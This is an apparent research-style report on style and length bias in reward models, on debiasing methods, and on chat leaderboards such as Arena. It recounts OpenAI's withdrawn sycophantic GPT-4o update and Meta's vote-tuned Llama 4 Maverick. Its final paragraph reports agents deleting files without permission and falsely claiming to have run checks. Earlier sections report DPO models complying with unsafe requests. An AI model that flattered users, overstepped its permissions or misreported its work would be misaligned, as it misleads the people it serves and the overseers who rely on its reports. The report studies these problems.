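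The runs without a penalty matter most for the dispute about preference training. In those runs, ordinary preference training caused no measurable change in the model's confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the harm in the other runs came from the attempt to correct a style bias.

This result counts against the simple view that style crowds out substance, but it comes from a single experiment with one small chatbot and one reward model. Meta had also already post-trained the chatbot, so its starting level would have included any harm from that stage.

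The penalty was also an imprecise way to remove a bias. Its size was chosen rather than calculated from the reward model's measured reliance on length, as in the standard correction. Skywork's developers had also already countered length bias in their training data, so the penalty may have been applied to a reward model that no longer favoured length much.

It is also unclear how much the rise in confidence contributed to the fall in accuracy. Confidence rose by only four points, and a model pushed to be brief might answer less accurately simply because it reasons less before answering. A run that limited length while holding confidence steady would help separate these explanations.

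### Corrections that passed their own tests

Lamparth and colleagues then re-tested a length correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts that curve from the reward. They applied it to five reward models and used each to pick the best of several answers.

The correction worked very well by the usual measure, which is the correlation between reward and length calculated over all answers together. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of this correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

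That figure mixes answers to different prompts. Hard questions may attract long answers and low scores, for example. This would affect the overall correlation but not which answer wins, because competing answers respond to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three of them had a larger length bias than before, regardless of direction. On school maths problems, all five models favoured longer answers, and the bias of the four newer ones had also grown.

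The effect on quality was mixed. The length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others. Accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points in one case. The researchers also re-tested the method from Fein and colleagues that removes a length direction from a reward model's internal state. It did better, improving results for four of the five reward models.

They then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence to certify success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the drop appeared only in the re-tests. Another 12 reported better answers after the correction but not what happened to a stated list of other traits. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the resulting answers. None of the 30 measured confidence in the answers, the trait that changed in the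 GRPO experiment.

The published corrections offer little evidence on whether style bias was reducing honesty, because hardly any papers checked whether honesty improved after the bias was removed. The survey doesn't show that the corrections failed, and many probably helped. Its standard is demanding, since a paper has to show that nothing else on a list of traits got worse.

### Switching off neurons that track style

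Two methods from 2026 correct several reward model biases, not just length, without retraining the model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents one called CIRM, which changes individual neurons while the reward model scores an answer.

They target five traits: length, the number of paragraphs, the number of exclamation marks, bold text, and how many words the answer shares with the prompt. Using 500 examples, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each trait, positively or negatively. When the reward model scores a new answer, they set each of those neurons to its median activity. The neurons selected for length, for example, then send the same signal to the rest of the network whether the answer is short or long.

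The paper's opening example compares two answers to a question about why leaves change colour. One is long, has bold text and invents an "autumn hormone", while the other is short and correct. The original reward model scores the false answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468, but CIRM ranks the correct answer higher.

The correction in this example reverses the ranking only by a small margin. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the false answer would win 50.4% of the time before the correction, and the true answer would win 51.6% of the time after it. Both results are close to even, although the reward model should have scored the true answer much higher.

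Shinoda and colleagues tested two reward models, GRM with 2 billion parameters and FsfairX with 7 billion. The table shows their accuracy on RM-Bench, where the correct answer is more elaborate than the wrong one in easy comparisons and plainer in hard ones. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the curve-fitting method.

| Correction | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
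| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Curve fitting | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

A test made up only of hard comparisons can be misleading. Curve fitting raised the reward model FsfairX's accuracy on hard comparisons by 30 points but lowered it on easy ones by 29. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so curve fitting had mostly replaced a bias towards elaborate answers with a bias against them.

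CIRM avoids this trade-off, as its developers claim, but largely because it changes little. It gained two points on the hard comparisons with GRM and lost almost one with FsfairX. On another benchmark, RewardBench, accuracy when the better answer was shorter rose by only 0.1 points for each model.

The researchers then trained chatbots on the corrected scores, which meets part of the standard that Lamparth and colleagues set. They had each reward model rank five answers to each of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, paired the best answer with the worst, and trained a Llama and a Gemma chatbot on the pairs with DPO. CIRM raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four combinations of reward model and chatbot. The ordinary win rate rose in three of the four, and scores on MT-Bench rose in two and fell in two.

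The length of the answers changed by about 2% at most. A simple length penalty shortened them by 17% to 28%. It also produced larger gains in the length-adjusted win rate, but lowered the ordinary win rate every time. Which correction looks better therefore depends on whether the AI judge's preference for long answers counts as a bias.

Shinoda and colleagues also report that CIRM improves alignment on TruthfulQA, which is closer to a test of honesty than the other two benchmarks. But none of the three would show whether a chatbot had become overconfident or more inclined to agree with its users, so CIRM's gains could have come with either problem.

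### Choosing a correction for each dataset

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the reward head, a different part of the reward model. The reward head is a list of weights w, which most reward models multiply by the internal state h in the last step to get the score.

The researchers first train a sparse autoencoder to detect traits such as length, confidence and sycophancy in the model's internal state. They train it on the differences between chosen and rejected answers and reserve one of its features for each trait. They use natural differences between answers to tie each feature to its trait, and controlled rewrites to set its direction. For example, lengthened and shortened versions of an answer show which way the length feature should move.

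Next, the method finds the direction C in the internal state that varies with the trait, and reduces the head's weight along it:

w_new = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

With λ = 1, that direction has no effect on the head's scores. Removing a direction from the head gives the same scores as removing it from the head's input state, so this closely resembles the correction by Fein and colleagues, except that it finds the direction differently and has an adjustable strength. Liu and colleagues choose the strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount.

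Finally, BiasReducer selects which traits to correct in a new dataset by ranking them on how closely each one tracks the reward there and how much correcting it would change the scores. This doesn't require data on which answers people preferred. One version applies only the top-ranked correction, and a stronger version combines several.

The researchers tested the stronger version on five reward models. On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. The better of two methods that retrain the reward model reached 56.8%. Removing several style biases therefore helped these models choose a plain correct answer over an elaborate wrong one.

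They also built a test called Arena-StyleConflict from cases in a public collection of arena votes where people chose the shorter or plainer answer, against the usual preference for style. The five reward models originally agreed with people in only about 33% of these cases on average, much worse than guessing. The most biased model, based on Mistral, agreed in 20%.

This is some of the clearest evidence that style can outweigh whatever people valued in the other answer. However, the test selects cases where style and human choice conflict, so a reward model that favors style at all will tend to do badly on it. The votes also don't record whether people chose the plainer answer because it was more accurate or for some other reason, such as just wanting something short.

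BiasReducer raised average agreement by 18 points, to about 51%. The Mistral model improved the most, from 20% to 56%, while the smallest gain was from 36% to 44%. An average near 50% suggests that the corrected reward models had mostly stopped favoring the more elaborate answer but were still little better than chance at picking the one people preferred. If the style bias had been masking an otherwise good measure of quality, removing it should have raised agreement well above 50%. Of the four models with the clearest results, only InternLM2 reached that level, at 70%.

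A reward model could also get a perfect score on Arena-StyleConflict by always choosing the plainer answer. The limit on lost accuracy partly guards against this, but a matching set of votes for the more elaborate answer would be a better check.

Liu and colleagues come closer to the standard than most earlier work because they examined what chatbots produced under the original and edited rewards. They used the Mistral reward model, which had improved most on the arena test, to pick the best of several answers and to train two small chatbots with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers. With the edited reward, needless length and sycophancy decreased, while overall quality stayed about the same.

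Sycophancy fell along with length, which is encouraging because a length correction alone might have raised it. But quality didn't clearly improve, so style doesn't seem to have been displacing much that the judge could detect. Ratings of quality, length and sycophancy might not show whether the chatbots had become more accurate or less overconfident.

### Checking the data before training

A developer could instead look for unwanted lessons in the preference pairs and deal with them before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using Dolci, an openly released dataset, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then trained the model to test their predictions, which studies of preference data rarely do.

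They ran a sparse autoencoder over the answers and grouped features that tend to be active together. They also grouped the answer pairs by topic, ignoring which answer raters had chosen. For each combination of topic and feature group, they measured whether the features appeared more in chosen or in rejected answers, compared with the rest of the dataset. This comparison keeps a general tendency, such as chosen answers being longer, from making every feature look rewarded. It would also cancel out a preference for bold text that was equally strong on every topic.

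The researchers sampled answers from the model before and after DPO and checked which features had changed. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed. A second version of the audit, which looks for lessons that apply only to certain kinds of prompt, explained only 58%, partly because such prompts often make up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures come from prompts in Dolci and measure changes in features, so the predictions might be less accurate for the model's behaviour on other prompts.

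The audit found preference pairs that rewarded formatting and others that rewarded complying with unsafe requests. Users could get unsafe answers from the model more easily after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. In one example, the supervised fine-tuned model refused and redirected the user, while the DPO model mostly complied and added disclaimers. The DPO model also went along more readily with users' speculative ideas about physics.

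Preference training did reduce safety here, and the audit traces the loss to the content of the chosen answers. Correcting for headings or bold type would leave the pairs with those answers in the data.

Bhalla and colleagues tested several ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait. One subtracts a score for the trait from the reward, and another filters out the parts of the data that carry it. The other two induce the trait during training, either by pushing the model's internal state towards it or by adding a prompt instruction that asks for it. Because the model already produces the trait, training is less likely to build it in. Developers remove the push or the instruction afterwards.

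They first tried these methods on traits they had planted themselves, including overconfidence. Altering 5% of the training data so that the chosen answers showed the trait was enough for the model to learn it. All four methods could reduce it, though filtering individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread across a whole answer.

Formatting traits often consist of a few specific symbols, and token filtering was among the best methods for correcting them, along with subtracting a score from the reward. The researchers tracked bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. Correcting one trait also brought the others back towards their level before DPO, and accuracy on general benchmarks mostly did not drop.

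That is the opposite of what happened with the length penalty, and the two-trait example suggests why. Removing the reward for one trait lowers any trait that tends to appear with it and raises any trait that tends to appear without it. Answers with tables probably also have more bold type, so both decline together. Shorter answers, however, have less room to express doubt. A developer who removes a formatting bias may get plainer answers with few side effects, but one who penalises length should check whether the model now sounds too certain.

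## Chat leaderboards and released products

The Arena leaderboard is the largest public record of people choosing between chatbot answers. Researchers at LMSYS, a group that began at Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. By 18 November 2026, its text ranking covered 422 models and used about 9.2 million votes, according to Arena.

### How votes become a ranking

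On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals the names. Votes cast by people who already know the names don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site is free and open to everyone, which *Chatbot Arena* (2024) presents as a way to get fresh, realistic prompts. This also means that the voters are people who enjoy comparing chatbots, and nobody asks them to check facts. The scores are precise because there are nine million votes, but they reflect the preferences of a self-selected group who may not be typical users.

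The ranking uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model, but gives each model one score for all its answers. The site displays the scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. In November 2026, the leading model was five points ahead of the second, which means winning 50.7% of votes between the two, and 35 points ahead of the fifteenth, which means winning 55%. These gaps are so small that even a mild preference for one style could reorder the top models.

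Style control adds the style of the two answers to the same formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values compare the two answers on length in tokens, number of headings, number of lists and amount of bold type. Each is the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the γ coefficients and the model scores together from the votes. A model that wins partly because it writes long answers then gets a lower score, because the length coefficient accounts for some of its wins.

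### What the first style-controlled ranking showed

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method in August 2024 and gave these coefficients:

| Style features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS rescaled the features to make their coefficients comparable. If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the time, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins about 51%. The length advantage equals about 43 points on the leaderboard's scale, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in 2026. A model would need that advantage in every comparison to gain all 43 points.

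The list coefficient drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, while the length coefficient hardly changes when formatting is added. Most of the apparent reward for lists was therefore a reward for the length of the answers containing them. The effect of lists is much weaker than the 19-point advantage for formatting that Movva and colleagues found in arena votes, perhaps because their analysis didn't adjust for which model wrote each answer.

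The adjustment still moved several well-known models a long way.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, had puzzled people by ranking alongside much larger ones. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, based on reading some of the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attributed the ranking to GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks and to Claude's frequent refusals. Style control adjusts for the lists but not the refusals, so it corrects only part of that advantage.

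LMSYS said that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in the overall ranking it stayed sixth. It gained one place on hard prompts.

The corrected ranking isn't necessarily the true one. LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. An answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step is longer and more likely to be right, and the style-control regression could attribute some of that benefit to a preference for length and so underrate the model.

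### How the leaderboard treats style now

Arena seems to have made style control the default for ordinary chat. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* an exception for the search leaderboard, because style had different effects there. In April 2026, it released its past rankings for text, images, search and documents with and without style control. Scale AI, which sells training data, runs a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for length and formatting, as well as for how long an answer takes to load, according to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

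The current order of the older models resembles the 2024 ranking with style control. In November 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 234th, Claude 3 Opus 263rd and GPT-4o mini 272nd. In the 2024 ranking without style control, GPT-4o mini was level with Sonnet and ten places above Opus.

Style control has sometimes changed which of the newer models ranks first. In early 2025, xAI's Grok 3 tied for first on the ordinary ranking but came third with style control. The difference is small, but it matters because developers advertise first place.

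Length and Markdown are also only part of style. After LMArena noticed that newer models had become more emotionally expressive, its 2025 *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also adjusted for the number of emoji and for sentiment, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Confidence and flattery are harder to measure. Adjusting the ranking also doesn't change the votes, so a developer who trains on them still trains on whatever the voters liked. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that since July 2026 Arena has offered evaluations by reward models built on its users' votes. Such a model would also learn voters' preference for longer answers unless someone removed it.

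### Votes compared with checked facts

In July 2026, Arena began to measure directly whether popular models are less accurate, which style control can't show. It samples contests, extracts the claims that someone could check on the web, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality, and a larger gap counts as a clearer win. An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with a truthful answer and beats a false one. Users can see a ranking that combines votes and factuality, with factuality weighted at 25% by default.

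The first results covered about 130,000 text contests and 1.3 million claims. Models averaged five checkable claims per answer, and 87% of the claims were true, or roughly two false claims for every three answers. Popularity and factuality had only a weak positive correlation across models. Most of the top models by votes fell as the weight on factuality rose, with heavy falls for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1. Claude models were generally more popular than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual.

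The fall of the top models is weaker evidence than it sounds. When two measures are only weakly related, the models that lead on one will usually be closer to average on the other, whatever the reason. The trend over time is more interesting, because popularity has climbed for nearly every developer while only OpenAI's flagship models have become steadily more factual. So a rise in votes is poor evidence that a model has become more accurate, which is a problem for anyone who uses votes as a general measure of quality.

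These figures still don't show that style is responsible. Arena defends style as part of communicating well, and says the deeper worry is that polished answers hide errors. To test that, it could compare pairs of equally factual answers with pairs in which the more polished answer is wrong, and check whether voters prefer the more polished answer as often in both. Because the measure is of accuracy, it also can't distinguish a model that is mistaken from one that is bluffing.

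### The two Llama 4 Mavericks

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a second-place leaderboard score of 1417 for Maverick, the larger of the two models it released. An experimental version tuned for conversation earned that score, and it differed from the version people could download.

Within days, LMArena said in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what LMArena expected from developers. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, changed its policies, and added the released version to the leaderboard, where it entered in 32nd place.

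The published contests contained long, chatty answers with plenty of emoji, and LMArena's early analysis found that style and tone had been important. But its style-controlled ranking, which adjusts for length and Markdown, had placed the experimental version fifth, only three places lower than the unadjusted ranking did. Replacing the experimental version with the released one lowered the model's unadjusted rank by 30 places. The rankings can't show whether most of the experimental version's advantage came from things the adjustment didn't count, such as humour, warmth and emoji, or whether it was also better in substance.

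The gap between the experimental and released versions of Maverick has lasted. In December 2025, a worked example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, without style control, ranked the experimental version just below a preview of Grok 3 and just above Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Grok 3 preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 154th and 157th in November 2026, and the released Maverick was 255th. The comparison is rough, because the two rankings use different votes and probably treat style differently, but it suggests that the two models named Maverick are about 100 places apart.

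This is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to win votes and that the gain can be large. The ranking doesn't measure honesty or safety, so it can't show whether either was lost. Meta released a different model, which could mean that it didn't consider the vote-winning version the better product.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, it lists only models that are generally available to the public. When a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers can still test several unreleased versions under code names, and Arena invites voters to influence which of them go forward. Picking the most popular of many versions is also a form of preference optimisation, even if no model is trained on the votes.

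### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Later the same month, OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions over the weekend to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

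OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In the second post, OpenAI explains that it trains such updates on several reward signals at once and must decide how to weight them. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

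The formula for KL-penalised training shows how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal lowers the reward for a flattering answer by 0.3 and the new signal raises it by 0.4, for a net gain of 0.1. With β at 0.1, training on the main signal alone divides the odds of a flattering answer by about 20, while training on both signals multiplies them by about 2.7.

OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But none of the checks used to decide the launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already prohibited it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive evaluations and user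 trials, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to offer some users an optional early testing phase, give more weight to hands-on checks, and announce even subtle updates.

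The episode supports the broad claim that pleasing raters can make a model less honest. It gives little support to the narrower claim about style, because the fault was telling people what they wanted to hear, which would have been just as bad in plain paragraphs. Tone mattered mainly as a warning sign that testers noticed but that didn't show up in the measurements.

Even for the broad claim, the evidence is a company's account of its own mistake, not an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a version trained without the thumbs data. Those ratings also apply to single answers, so they aren't strictly preference pairs, although they reward much the same thing. Still, OpenAI's explanation is believable because the direction of the effect agrees with laboratory work on sycophancy.

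### What developers have disclosed since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default, describes how the company trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On its offline test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

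In the same report, the main GPT-5 model made factual errors in a 26% smaller share of its claims than GPT-4o did, on prompts typical of ChatGPT use and with web browsing available. OpenAI reduced both flattery and factual errors in this release, which shows that the two goals are compatible. It doesn't show that one reduction caused the other, since GPT-5 was a new model with new data and training methods.

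Many users found GPT-5 cold and asked for GPT-4o back, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. It then made GPT-5 warmer and said that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If that is right, developers can, with enough care, make a model warmer without making it more sycophantic. That is more encouraging than Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warmer models made more errors, but a test for sycophancy wouldn't necessarily detect the general loss of accuracy they found.

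Developers also correct style without further training. The standing instructions that Anthropic published for its Claude 4 models in May 2025 tell the model not to open by calling a question great or fascinating, and to avoid bullet points in casual conversation and in most reports and explanations. Anthropic probably wrote these instructions because the trained model tended to do these things. But the instructions don't show whether the habits came from preference pairs, example answers or pretraining text.

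This uncertainty affects all the recent models. Developers now combine human preferences with rewards for correct maths and working code, scores based on written rules, and targeted penalties like OpenAI's, but they rarely publish the proportions. They also choose which problems to disclose. A company has to explain why it publicly withdrew an update, but it may never report a slight loss of accuracy that no user notices.

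Independent measurements of released products help with the second problem. In October 2026, Arena published an Alignment Index based on 90,000 sessions in which people gave tasks to 27 models working as agents. It tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished work. Newer generations did better, though even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they hadn't run. If preference training has been steadily making products less honest, other parts of their training must have more than made up for it on these measures.
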